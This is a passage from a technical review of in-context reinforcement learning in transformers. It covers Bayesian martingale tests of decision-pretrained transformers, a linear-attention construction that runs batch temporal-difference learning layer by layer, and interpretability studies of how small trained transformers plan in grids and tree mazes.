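The compliance problem recurs here because the imagined log looks like the work of an expert who knew the task, but the network processes it as ordinary data. The martingale failures of DPT′, including those of the version that ignores order, are therefore evidence against posterior sampling only if the drift is larger than this effect would produce.

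GDPT provides a fairer test because it learns the reward that followed whatever action Thompson sampling took. In normal bandits there is still a mismatch, because the sampler that supplies the action labels assumes a normal prior, while the tasks' average rewards are drawn uniformly, so even an ideal GDPT could drift a little. In Bernoulli bandits the options' reward probabilities are also drawn uniformly, but the Thompson sampler can match that prior exactly.

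In Bernoulli bandits, d was at most 0.05 when GDPT started from its own logs of 50 pulls, but ranged from 0.15 to above 0.53 when it started from logs of 200 or more. GDPT therefore drifts and cannot be an exact posterior sampler. However, beliefs barely change after hundreds of pulls, so a drift of a fraction of a percentage point could produce a large d. Each result also comes from a single starting log.

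### A Bayesian who expects change

The order of results does matter to a Bayesian who believes the bandit can change. Suppose X is good or bad as before, but has a 20 per cent chance of switching to the other state after each pull. The probability that X will be good on the next pull is then 0.41 after a payment followed by no payment, and 0.59 after the same results in the opposite order. A Bayesian who assumed a stable bandit would estimate 0.5 in both cases.

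Such a learner would also fail the martingale test. If it assigns an 80 per cent probability to X being good now, its expected probability that X will be good on the next pull is only 68 per cent, because X may have switched by then.

The proof of the first condition rules out this case by assuming that the chance of each reward, given the task and the action, does not depend on earlier events. Chen and colleagues argue that DPT′ and GDPT meet this assumption by construction, since they predict rewards with a normal distribution. But that choice fixes only the shape of the forecast for the next reward. A network could still give recent rewards more weight when computing the distribution's mean.

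Order sensitivity is still evidence against the theory of DPT, which predicts Bayesian inference with a prior that matches the training tasks. Every training bandit was stable, so a network that acts as if the bandits change has not learned that prior, even if its behaviour is consistent with a different one. The objection that order-sensitive behaviour could still be Bayesian is stronger for a language model, because the order of events usually matters in text.

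### Earlier tests on language models and the replies

Chen and colleagues follow a test that Falck, Wang and Holmes ran on language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). The models, which included Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. They continued lists of random outcomes rather than choosing actions for reward. If the order of the outcomes carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast for the next outcome must equal its average forecast for any later one.

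After 50 outcomes of 0 or 1, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner for the next 25 outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models deviated more often when the continuation was 100 outcomes long. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even in a short continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were written as patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

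In a separate test, Falck and colleagues measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more data. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data.

Falck and colleagues took care not to reject the Bayesian account over occasional errors. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations and designed their statistics to limit the effect of outliers. They concluded that in-context learning in the models they tested is not Bayesian.

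*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that sensitivity to order refutes exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model can still come close in code length, the number of bits needed to record a sequence using the model's probabilities. Suppose the probability of a reward is 0.70, which a Bayesian predicts correctly, while a model always predicts 0.72. Recording 500 outcomes takes about 441 bits with the Bayesian's probabilities and about 0.7 bits more with the model's. A significance test with thousands of samples could easily detect the model's error, although it barely affects prediction.

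This reply is persuasive for prediction but does not fully apply to choices. When two options are almost equally good, a small prediction error can change which one the network chooses. Choosing the slightly worse option loses little reward, which may be why GDPT can match Thompson sampling's regret even though its action probabilities differ.

Other researchers use the Bayesian conditions as a goal. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the Bayesian description as only approximate when language models generate long sequences. Its method encourages generation that does not depend on order and filters out non-Bayesian continuations. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the assumption about order and applies the martingale condition to a model's successive answers to a question. If the condition holds, the answer probabilities converge, and the spread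 of their possible limits measures the model's uncertainty.

However, a model can be coherent without learning well. A network that gave X and Y a probability of 0.5 each after every log would never improve, but it would pass both tests that Chen and colleagues used.

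## How a linear-attention transformer carries out temporal-difference learning

We can read the algorithm directly from the weights of one small kind of transformer. Wang and colleagues constructed a linear-attention transformer that performs one step of batch TD in each layer, and they found nearly the same weights in networks they trained only to predict values.

### One layer as one step of batch TD

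The network's input is a prompt matrix Z. Each column except the last describes one transition, stacking the features x of the current state, the discounted features γx′ of the next state, and the reward r. The last column, the query, contains the features of the state whose value we want, with zeros below them.

The eight textbook episodes contain nine transitions. The table shows their prompt matrix with one-hot features, which mark the state with a 1 and every other state with a 0. The features for the end of an episode are all zeros, and γ = 1.

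| Row of Z | A to B, pays 0 (1 column) | B to end, pays 1 (6 columns) | B to end, pays 0 (2 columns) | Query about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state: A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Current state: B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next state: A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next state: B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each layer changes this matrix by the rule

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ),

where n is the number of transitions. ZᵀQZ contains a match score for every pair of columns. Since linear attention has no softmax, the scores can be negative and need not sum to one. P determines what each column sends to the others, and M is a fixed mask that stops the query column from sending anything.

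In the construction, P is zero except for a 1 in its bottom right corner, so each column sends only its bottom number and the layer changes only the bottom row. The first rows of Q contain the blocks −αI and αI, where I is the identity matrix, and the rest of Q is zero. The score between a sending column i and a receiving column j is therefore αxᵢᵀ(γxⱼ′ − xⱼ).

If y stands for a column's bottom number, the layer computes

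yⱼ ← yⱼ + (α/n) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ(γxⱼ′ − xⱼ),

with the sum over all transitions i. We can collect everything that does not depend on the receiving column into one list of numbers:

Δw = (α/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so that yⱼ ← yⱼ + Δwᵀ(γxⱼ′ − xⱼ).

Let w be the total of these changes over the layers so far, starting from zero. Because yⱼ starts as the reward rⱼ, after any number of layers it equals

yⱼ = rⱼ + γwᵀxⱼ′ − wᵀxⱼ.

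This is the TD error of transition j for a learner that values each state at wᵀx. Δw is therefore the step size α times the average, over transitions, of the TD error times the features. This is one step of batch TD(0) (TD with λ = 0), and the next layer repeats it with the updated errors. The query column has no reward and no next state, so its bottom number is −wᵀx. The network reverses the sign and outputs wᵀx as the value estimate.

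The network's activations hold a separate TD error in each transition's column, but never the list w or a table of values. In the example below, the columns for B hold 0.25 after the first layer if the transition was rewarded and −0.75 if it was not. A planner that uses certainty equivalence needs only B's average reward, so these separate errors could distinguish batch TD from planning even when both methods reach the same values.

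### The eight episodes, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues define tasks that never end, with γ below 1, but their proof holds for any numbers in the transition columns, so it also covers these episodes. With a step size of 9/8, each layer multiplies the summed errors by (9/8)/9 = 1/8.

In the first layer w is zero, so the errors are just the rewards. The rewards from B add up to 6, which gives V(B) = 6/8 = 0.75, while A paid nothing and stays at 0. The errors for B now add up to zero, so V(B) does not change again. The error for the move from A to B has become 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and the second layer adds an eighth of it to V(A). Each further layer closes an eighth of the remaining gap, so that after L layers

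V(A) = 0.75(1 − (7/8)^(L−1)).

| Layers | TD error for A to B | V(B) | V(A) | Choice between A and a sure 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0 | Takes 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.75 | 0.094 | Takes 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.75 | 0.310 | Takes 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.258 | 0.75 | 0.492 | Takes 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.525 | Enters A |
| 15 | 0.116 | 0.75 | 0.634 | Enters A |

With one layer, the network's estimates for both states exactly match Monte Carlo's. A player who relied on a network with fewer than ten layers would make the same choice as a Monte Carlo player, even though the network runs batch TD.

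A larger step size helps only a little. Above 9/4, the estimate for B overshoots by more with each layer, because B's eight transitions all move it in the same direction. Below that limit, each layer closes less than a quarter of the gap for A. Estimates for rarely visited states improve slowly because frequently visited states limit the step size.

The proof also holds for any matrix C in place of αI, including one with a separate step size for each feature. A step of 9 for A and 9/8 for B would give both states a value of 0.75 after two layers. With these steps, batch TD divides each state's total change by its number of visits and so matches policy evaluation in the estimated model. But C is part of the fixed weights and visit counts differ between prompts, so no single C can do this for every prompt.

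Repeating a transition in the prompt could separate a shallow TD network from a planner. Suppose the transition from A to B appears eight times instead of once. A certainty-equivalence planner would still value A at 0.75, because in its estimated model A still always leads to B with reward 0. A five-layer TD network with the same step size would raise its estimate from 0.31 to 0.66. A Bayesian agent with uniform priors would also raise its estimate, from 0.47 to 0.63, because it would treat the copies as further evidence that A leads to B. The test would not separate TD from the Bayesian account.

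### Depth and horizon

With one-hot features, a reward travels back one transition per layer, so an L-layer network's value estimate for a state uses only rewards up to L − 1 transitions later. If states share features, the limit is less strict, because a reward in one state immediately changes the values of all states that resemble it.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the error in an idealised case where the prompt lists every state once, with its one-hot features, its reward and its expected next features (the true transition probabilities multiplied by γ). Each layer then replaces each state's estimated value with its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. After L layers, the largest error is at most γ^L times the largest true value.

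This bound is exact if every reward is the same. With γ = 0.9, the network captures 27 per cent of the value after three layers, 79 per cent after 15 and 96 per cent after 30. Capturing 95 per cent takes 29 layers with γ = 0.9 and 299 with γ = 0.99. The required depth therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead a learner has to look.

When the prompt contains expected next features, it gives the network the true model of the game, and the layers perform ordinary policy evaluation in that model, which is a form of planning. The same weights perform batch TD when the prompt contains sampled transitions. So whether this network counts as model-free or model-based depends on its prompt as well as its weights.

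A network can also use generated steps in place of layers. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, constructed a single linear-attention layer that outputs the updated w. The network adds this output to its prompt as a new column and runs again, as a language model does when it writes out intermediate reasoning. Each run performs one step of batch TD, so in the A–B game 15 generated steps would give the same estimate for A (0.63) as 15 layers.

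Xie and colleagues proved that each step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor until it reaches a floor roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of transitions. More steps cannot lower the floor, because they reuse the same data. In the A–B game, more steps would bring V(A) closer to 0.75, but that estimate would still be based on a single visit to A.

### The weights that training finds

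A hand-built network shows only that a transformer can run TD, so Wang and colleagues tested whether training would lead to those weights. They trained three-layer networks on random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem. From most of its ten states, the process moves one or two states forward, and from the last it returns to a random state. For each task, they drew new transition probabilities, rewards and features. Each state had four features, and each prompt contained 30 transitions, with γ = 0.9.

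The three layers shared one P and one Q, each a 9×9 matrix. Wang and colleagues let training adjust all 162 entries, with none fixed at zero. They trained on 4,000 tasks with about 320 weight updates per task, and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They also used TD to train the network, applying it to the network's estimate for the query state. The training error depended only on the network's outputs, not on how the layers used the prompt.

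The learned matrices closely matched the construction. In P, only the bottom right entry grew large. In Q, the two blocks approached −I and I, and the other entries stayed near zero. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues divided each matrix by its largest entry and reversed the signs of both matrices where necessary. Neither change affects the type of algorithm, since the scale only sets the step size and the two sign changes cancel.

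This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and TD errors, because the weights determine everything the network computes. Small leftover entries could still affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also compared the network's estimates with those of batch TD with a fitted step size, and reached the same conclusion. Networks with two or four layers also learned the construction, as did networks whose layers did not share weights.

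In-context TD appeared only when both the transition probabilities and the features varied across tasks. This is probably because the network can store part of the answer in its weights when either is fixed. If the transitions never change, for example, each state's value is the same weighted sum of rewards in every task, so the network has less to compute from the prompt.

The networks with one layer learned a different matrix, in which the second block of Q was zero. That block brings in the value of the next state, and in the first layer all value estimates are still zero, so it has no effect on the output. A one-layer network therefore does not bootstrap. It computes

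w = (α/n) Σ rx,

which is the first step of TD but also what a learner interested only in immediate rewards might compute. The evidence for in-context TD comes from the networks with at least two layers.

### What the invariant-set theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also gave a partial mathematical explanation of why training finds these weights. An invariant set is a set of weights that training cannot leave once it has entered. Their set contains all one-layer networks of the following form:

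- P is zero except for a number η in its bottom right corner.
- Q is zero except for a block cI in its upper left corner and a block c′I directly below it.

The theorem assumes that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards, and that reordering the features or reversing their signs does not change their distribution. Features drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the experiments, meet these conditions.

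The proof relies on these symmetries. If the weights are in the set, reversing the sign of every feature in a task leaves the network's value estimates unchanged, because each estimate multiplies two features together. But it also reverses the sign of the training updates to some entries of P and Q. The original and reversed tasks are equally likely, so these updates average to zero and the entries stay at zero.

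By the same argument, reversing the sign of one feature at a time shows that the off-diagonal entries in the two blocks of Q receive no updates. Reordering the features shows that all entries on a block's diagonal receive the same average update. A block that starts as a multiple of the identity matrix I therefore remains one.

The theorem does not show that training ever enters the set, and it applies only to the average update over all tasks, whereas real training uses random samples. The set also contains networks that do not run TD. If c′ is not zero, the network assigns part of the credit for a reward to the state that came after it, and if η is zero, the network outputs a value of 0 for every state.

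I think the theorem's restriction to one layer is its most serious limitation, because a one-layer network does not bootstrap. The theorem helps explain why the learned matrices have such a simple pattern, but not why deeper networks learn to use the value of the next state.

### Other algorithms in the same architecture

Wang and colleagues proved that similar networks can express three other methods of policy evaluation. It is therefore more surprising that training found TD than it would be if linear attention could express only TD.

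**Residual gradient.** TD treats its target as fixed and changes only the value of the current state. The residual-gradient method also changes the value of the next state, using the update

w ← w + (α/n) Σ δ(x − γx′),

where δ is the TD error. The network needs only two more blocks in Q, with the signs of the first two reversed.

For **TD(λ)**, P and Q stay the same, but the mask M contains powers of λ, which pass each TD error back to earlier transitions.

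**Average-reward TD** measures values relative to the average reward per step instead of discounting later rewards. To run it, the network needs a second attention head (a second attention operation in the same layer) and an extra row in the prompt to store intermediate results.

Later work extends the approach to softmax attention (Xie and colleagues, *Beyond Linear Attention*) and to Q-learning (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026, *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*).

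The residual gradient was the only one of the three alternatives that the networks could realistically have learned in the training experiments. Average-reward TD needs a second head, which the trained networks did not have. TD(λ) needs a different mask from the one the researchers chose before training. Their mask treats all transitions alike, so the network's output cannot depend on the order of the transitions.

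The same mask also hinders Monte Carlo, which needs the order of the transitions. The network could recover that order by matching the next state in one column with the current state in another, but a sequence of 30 transitions through ten states must revisit some of them, so a column would often have several possible matches. The experiments therefore do not show that training would produce TD rather than Monte Carlo if both were equally available.

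The networks learned TD rather than the residual gradient, although the two constructions differ only in Q. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually find TD better than this simple version of the residual gradient. One known reason is that the residual-gradient method tries to reduce the squared TD error on each transition. Part of that error comes from the randomness of the next state, and the method distorts its values to reduce that part too. Most transitions in Boyan's chain are random, so TD should give more accurate values after enough steps. It is less clear whether this explains the result with only three layers.

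### Training on Monte Carlo returns

A simpler explanation is that the network runs TD in context because it was trained with TD. Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested this by replacing the TD target with the return, which removed bootstrapping from the training loss. For each target, they did 20 runs of 20,000 random tasks, using 30-layer networks with weights shared across layers and γ = 0.9. They computed each return by simulating 200 further steps from the state, after which discounting makes later rewards negligible.

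Training on either target produced the TD weights, and even the small leftover entries looked similar. With either target, the trained networks also made smaller errors on new tasks as the prompt grew longer.

However, these networks could not have run Monte Carlo in context, whatever their training target, because their training prompts contained no sequences of rewards from which to compute returns. Each prompt listed each state once, with its immediate reward and expected next features. The experiment is good evidence that the networks do not copy their training method, but it does not show that they would run TD rather than Monte Carlo if the prompt contained whole episodes in order. A better test would train networks with both targets on such prompts, using a mask or position markers that let them use the order.

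Wang, Chandra and Zhang also proved that the TD weights globally minimise the training loss in the limit of infinitely many layers. They measured this loss by the size of the average weight update, which cannot be negative. When it is zero, training has no average tendency to change the weights. For the TD weights, the loss approaches zero as the number of layers grows, with either training target.

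The average update multiplies the network's prediction error by the gradient, which measures how much each weight affects the output. With the TD weights, the error shrinks at least as fast as γ^L and the gradient grows no faster than about L², so the average update approaches zero as L grows. This holds for both training targets, because an accurate value estimate agrees on average with the return and with the reward plus the discounted next value.

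This theorem extends the earlier result to many layers and so includes bootstrapping, but it has limits of its own.

- It applies to networks whose layers share weights and whose P and Q have most of the required zeros from the start. The prompt must also contain the expected next features.
- It describes infinitely deep networks. With γ = 0.9, the main part of the bound, L(L + 1)γ^L/2, rises until about 19 layers. At 30 layers it is still more than four times as large as at three, so it says little about the networks in the experiment.
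- It shows that the TD weights are one global minimiser, but there may be others. Any weights that gave exact values would also reduce the loss to zero, whatever method they used.

The last limit matters most for identifying the algorithm. The TD weights minimise the loss because they predict values accurately, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce them rather than weights that implement another accurate method.

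Xie and colleagues removed one of these restrictions in their work on generated steps. Their theorem uses sampled transitions instead of expected next features, and the number of generated steps, rather than the number of layers, grows without limit. They also trained a single layer on 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with 16 generated steps per prompt and all entries of P and Q trainable. The layer learned the pattern of their TD construction. But the prompt contained a separate space for w, and the network's output was fed back into that space at every step. This makes a step-by-step update of w easy to learn, so the result is weaker evidence that a network without such a space would learn the same method.

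## Interventions on small transformers trained to plan

The navigation transformer of Fang and Rajan has softmax attention, feed-forward layers and roughly nine million weights, so its algorithm is much harder to read from the weights than that of a linear-attention network with two small weight matrices. For a network like this, researchers search the activations for variables that a particular algorithm needs. They then change those variables, or block access to them, and check whether the network's choices change as they would if it were running that algorithm.

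### What each account predicts inside the network

The table applies the four accounts to the eight textbook episodes, in which A led to B once and the rewards from B averaged 0.75. The last column gives a change to the activations that should alter the network's value for A.

| Account | What the network should hold | Example from the eight episodes | Change that should alter the value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
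| TD | The estimated value of the next state, and a prediction error | V(B) = 0.75 and an error of 0.75 − V(A), at the move from A to B | Raising the estimate for B |
| Monte Carlo | The full return, attached to each visited state | A return of 0, attached to the visit to A | Raising the return attached to A |
| Model-based | Recorded transitions, retrieved one after another along a path | The move from A to B, then the rewards from B | Replacing the move from A to B with a move to the end |
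| Bayesian | Counts or other statistics that determine the posterior | One move to B in one visit to A, and six payments in eight visits to B | Raising the count of moves from A to B while their share stays at 100 per cent |

If a network runs TD the way the linear-attention network of Wang and colleagues does, its error for a given transition should usually shrink from layer to layer, as the error for the move from A to B did in the worked example.

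The accounts do not specify when the computation happens. A model-based network could retrieve transitions after it receives the state in which it must choose an action, or compute a plan earlier, while it processes the log. This difference is crucial for Fang and Rajan's results.

### Probes, attribution, masking and swapping

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, fitted to predict a variable such as the value of the current state. If the probe works on new tasks, the activations contain the variable in an easily readable form. But the probe may compute part of the prediction itself. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that a flexible probe can score well by memorising its labels. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a probe that predicts all the steps of a plan at once, because a probe that predicts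 them in order could infer later steps from its earlier predictions.

Another precaution is to fit the same kind of probe to the network's raw input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The smallest probes, with 160 parameters, predicted the network's future moves far better from its activations than from the board.

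Even an accurate probe may mislead about how a network represents a variable. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied a stricter test to recurrent networks trained with RL². They fitted one function to map the network's states to those of an exact Bayesian learner, and another to map the learner's states to the network's. They then checked whether the mapped states matched the actual ones and whether actions based on them earned the same return.

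A bandit shows why the mapping between network states and Bayesian states needs testing in both directions. A Bayesian who assumes a stable bandit has the same counts after rewards of 1, 0, 1 as after 0, 1, 1. If a network has different states for the two orders, a probe can still recover the counts from either state, but the counts don't determine which state the network is in. Kuo and colleagues found that networks trained only for reward could choose optimally even when their states matched the Bayesian states poorly. The match improved when the researchers added a module trained to predict the next observation and reward.

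Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributes to a choice. Fang and Rajan used integrated gradients, which compares the input x with a baseline x′:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x,

where F is the network's output for the optimal action. Any number that is the same in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it.

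Attention ablation, or masking, blocks the link between two positions by setting its attention weight to zero. If the network's choice stays the same, it did not need that link in that layer, though the same information may have reached it by another route. The reverse experiment leaves only a few links open, and if the choice stays the same, those links are sufficient.

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, runs the network on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. Suppose the goal is to the left in one prompt and to the right in the other. If copying the activation reverses the choice, the activation carries information that affects the choice. But near the end of the network, an activation may already contain the decision, and copying it would reverse the choice under any of the four accounts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based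 Language Models* (2024) describes a finer version, path patching, which changes an activation only along selected connections between components.

A swap can also test a precise hypothesis about what an activation represents, by checking whether performance stays the same. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) used causal scrubbing, which exchanges activations between prompts that agree on the variable the activation supposedly represents but differ in many other ways. If the model performs as well after the swap, the activation probably represents that variable and little else that matters to the task.

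### Fang and Rajan's tasks and the comparison with Q-learning

Fang and Rajan trained three-layer DPTs to predict the optimal action from a log of largely random exploration. The query state, where the model had to choose an action, came after the log, so the log's positions could not contain information about it.

In the first task, the agent looks for a reward in a 5×5 grid. Each environment has the same layout but a new reward location and a new ten-number code for each cell. The second task uses binary tree mazes with seven levels and up to 127 nodes. The agent can move to the left child, the right child or the parent, or stay where it is, and the reward is always at a leaf. The agent trains on mazes with some branches missing and is tested on the complete maze.

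For each task, Fang and Rajan trained networks from five random starting points with two training settings, and analysed the one that performed best. The main results therefore come from one network per task, although some analyses gave similar results in a six-layer version.

In the grid, the transformer earned close to the maximum return once the log contained a single reward. Fang and Rajan compared it with two Q-learning agents, one with a table of values and one with a neural network. Both agents trained repeatedly on the same log until their TD errors settled, which is a form of batch TD. They earned less than the transformer in both the grid and the tree mazes.

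Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this advantage. With a log of 800 steps in the tree maze, the tabular Q-learning agent did about as well as the transformer from states that it had visited before finding a reward, but worse from states that appeared only after the last reward. If the log records a move from node X to its left child Y near the end, but no move back, Q-learning has no recorded route from Y to the reward. The transformer, however, had learned during training that moving to the parent reverses a move to a child.

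This comparison does not rule out TD. If the tabular agent also received every recorded move in reverse, it could pass values back to Y. A fairer test would give Q-learning and a planner the same knowledge of how tree mazes work.

The transformer's shortcuts in the grid also depend on information from outside the recorded routes. Neighbouring cells had similar codes, so the network could estimate an unvisited cell's location from its resemblance to visited ones. Fang and Rajan tested for shortcuts with two arrangements of start, goal and roundabout path, each with 100 sets of cell codes. Removing the similarity between neighbouring cells' codes would show how far the shortcuts depend on it, but Fang and Rajan report this check only for the tree mazes.

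### The search for values and paths

Fang and Rajan looked for signs of model-free learning by fitting linear probes to the activations at the query position. The probes were trained to predict the value of the current state, which is γ raised to the number of moves to the goal. In the grid, the probes were accurate, with an average error of 0.04 in the last layer for γ = 0.8.

The probes were more accurate, however, when Fang and Rajan replaced the number of moves with the straight-line distance. If the goal is two cells to the right and two cells up, the agent needs four moves, so the value is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. The straight-line distance is 2.83 cells, which gives 0.53. This second number is not a useful value for an agent that cannot move diagonally, so the probes probably recovered the value from the network's representation of location.

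In the tree mazes, the probes predicted values well only within two or three steps of the reward. They fit well with a discount factor of γ = 0.4, but at that rate values fall to 0.06 after three steps. With γ = 0.8, which gives distant states useful values, the probes explained at most 53 per cent of the variance.

Fang and Rajan conclude that such a short-range signal could not guide the agent across the maze. That seems right, but a three-layer network that runs one sweep of one-step TD per layer would also spread reward information only about two or three steps. The probes therefore do not rule out that the network uses a little TD near the goal and another method elsewhere. Repeating them in the six-layer version would be a useful check, because this kind of TD should extend the range to about six steps.

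Another reason for caution is that Fang and Rajan's DPT outputs only an action. Much of the evidence for TD in context comes from networks that output values, such as those of Wang and colleagues and the transformer in *One for All*. The DPT could compare the actions available at the query without representing the state's value.

They looked for signs of planning in the transitions between the query and the goal. Attribution scores were high near both ends of the path and low in between. They then masked the query's access to every stored transition that involved a particular state, in one layer at a time. The network still chose correctly when the masked state was in the middle of the path.

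The attribution result is weaker than it looks, because the baseline removed only the actions from the log. Suppose the path runs from the query through X and Y to the goal. Without their actions, the stored transitions still show which states are connected, and a planner needs only the first action to choose. The actions at X and Y could therefore get scores close to zero even if the network retrieved every step of the path. But this would not explain the high scores near the goal.

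Masking provides better evidence that the query position does not need to retrieve the path step by step, but it is not conclusive on its own because information about a blocked state could have reached the query in another layer or through a neighbouring transition. Fang and Rajan found stronger evidence in the tree mazes. They let the query in the last layer attend only to stored transitions that involved the query state, and the model's choice did not change.

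### Direction to the goal and tagged transitions

Fang and Rajan infer a different strategy for each task. In the grid, the network computes the cells' relative positions and the angle from the query to the goal, then moves in that direction.

Their evidence comes from three kinds of measurement:

- By the second layer, linear probes could recover the query's position with an error of less than one cell in total, and the angle to the goal with high accuracy.
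- Masking stored transitions near the query or the goal harmed the choice in the second layer, but not in the first or third.
- Attention between stored transitions was mostly local in the first layer and more widespread in the second, as we would expect if the network linked neighbouring cells before building a larger map.

The strategy is plausible because it always works in an open grid. If the goal is three cells to the right and one cell up, the angle is about 18 degrees and moving right is optimal. But the evidence that the network uses the angle is indirect, because Fang and Rajan did not replace the encoded angle with a different one to see whether the agent turned. Adding a wall would also test this, since an agent that followed the angle would walk into it while a planner could go around.

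In the tree mazes, the optimal action is to move to a child in only six states, those on the path from the root to the reward. In the other 120 non-goal states, the optimal action is to move to the parent. A network that always moved to the parent would therefore be right in 95 per cent of non-goal states, but it would end up at the root and never reach a reward below it.

Fang and Rajan propose that the network follows this rule by default and makes exceptions for the six states. While it processes the log, it links transitions backwards from the goal to the root and tags those on the path. At the query, it searches for a tagged transition that involves the current state and, if there is one, reads the correct action from that transition.

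When Fang and Rajan removed all reward information, the network defaulted to the parent at every node except the root, which has no parent. They also restricted which transitions the query could attend to in the last layer. The network's choice was unaffected when the query could attend only to transitions that involved its own state and lay on the path, in either direction. The choice got worse when the query could attend only to transitions that involved its own state but lay off the path.

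Linear probes could also decode from a stored transition's activations whether it was on the path. They could decode the inverse action too, so the activations for a stored move from a left child to its parent also encoded "left". In the earlier layers, the probes were best at identifying path transitions near the goal and far from it. Transitions in the middle of the path became identifiable in later layers, which would make sense if the network needed to combine more transitions to classify them.

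The path has six transitions, but the stored positions can exchange information in only two layers before the query reads them for the last time. The network must therefore join longer segments or use other cues, such as the similar codes of neighbouring nodes, because adding one transition per layer would not cover the path.

Each token can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a transition recorded before the first reward cannot have a tag that depends on where the reward is. The tags must be on transitions recorded later, for example as the agent climbs back up from the leaf. This may explain why the network stores inverse actions, because the agent returns by moving from child to parent, while the query needs a move from parent to child. An experimenter could end the log at the first reward. If the network still chose correctly along the path, tagging could not be its only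 method.

### Planning before the query arrives

The tree-maze strategy depends on computation stored in context tokens, the positions that hold the log. Language models have a simpler version of this mechanism, called an induction head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) explains one form of it. Suppose "cat" is followed by "table" early in a text. A first-layer head copies information about "cat" into the position of "table", which then holds the result of a small computation as well as its original word. When "cat" appears again, a second-layer head finds that information at "table" and predicts "table" as the next word.

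*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two possible reasons why early positions contain information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model learns to compute something at an early position only because it helps at later ones. With "breadcrumbs", the model computes something for its prediction at the early position, and the result happens to help later too. In Fang and Rajan's training, only the query positions had a loss, so the model was not trained to predict anything at the stored transitions. Any useful computation there must therefore be pre-caching.

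They conclude that the network uses neither standard model-free nor standard model-based learning. They argue that every planning method has to retrieve the intermediate states at decision time, and they count only computation at the query position as decision time. But a model-based learner can compute the best action for every state in advance and look up the relevant one when the query arrives. It could then pass both the attribution and masking tests without using the intermediate states at the query.

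The tree-maze strategy looks like planning of this kind. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that finding the route from a tree's root to a goal requires first finding the route from the goal to the root, then reversing it. The downward route may branch at every step, but the upward route never does because every node has only one parent. Linking transitions backwards from the goal and storing their inverse actions is one way to find and reverse the upward route.

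Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and let them influence its actions. The tagged path is a plan, and it influences the choice. But a tree offers only one direct route to the reward, so the network has no alternatives to evaluate. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how far ahead a model computes from whether it considers alternative continuations. A maze with two routes of different lengths would test whether the network considers alternatives.

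The conclusion is more convincing for the grid. Calculating an angle from a map is neither TD nor a search through possible moves. The network may have learned this method because it worked so well on the training tasks. Every grid had the same shape, no obstacles and one reward, and each label was an optimal action. An accurate estimate of the direction to the reward was enough to predict the labels, so learning values or comparing routes would have helped little. Fang and Rajan accept that training on other tasks might produce more typical model-based strategies.

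### Planning in other small networks

Brinkmann and colleagues found that a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters retrieves a path step by step, as Fang and Rajan looked for at the query position. The prompt listed the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network had to output the path between them. It solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. The task has no rewards or exploration, so it tests planning with a given model, not in-context reinforcement learning.

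The first layer copies each connection's parent node into the position of its child. At the last position, the network then starts from the goal and moves up the tree one connection per layer. With six layers, it can cover five connections this way. Causal scrubbing supported this account, since performance on paths of up to five connections stayed close to its original level.

For longer paths, the network also computes partial routes at other positions in the prompt, such as at commas, and joins them at the end. A probe recovered these partial routes with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 93 out of 100. Swapping the activations at these positions had almost no effect on paths of up to five connections but a large effect on longer ones. When neither method was enough, the network used a simple heuristic that favoured child nodes that had children of their own.

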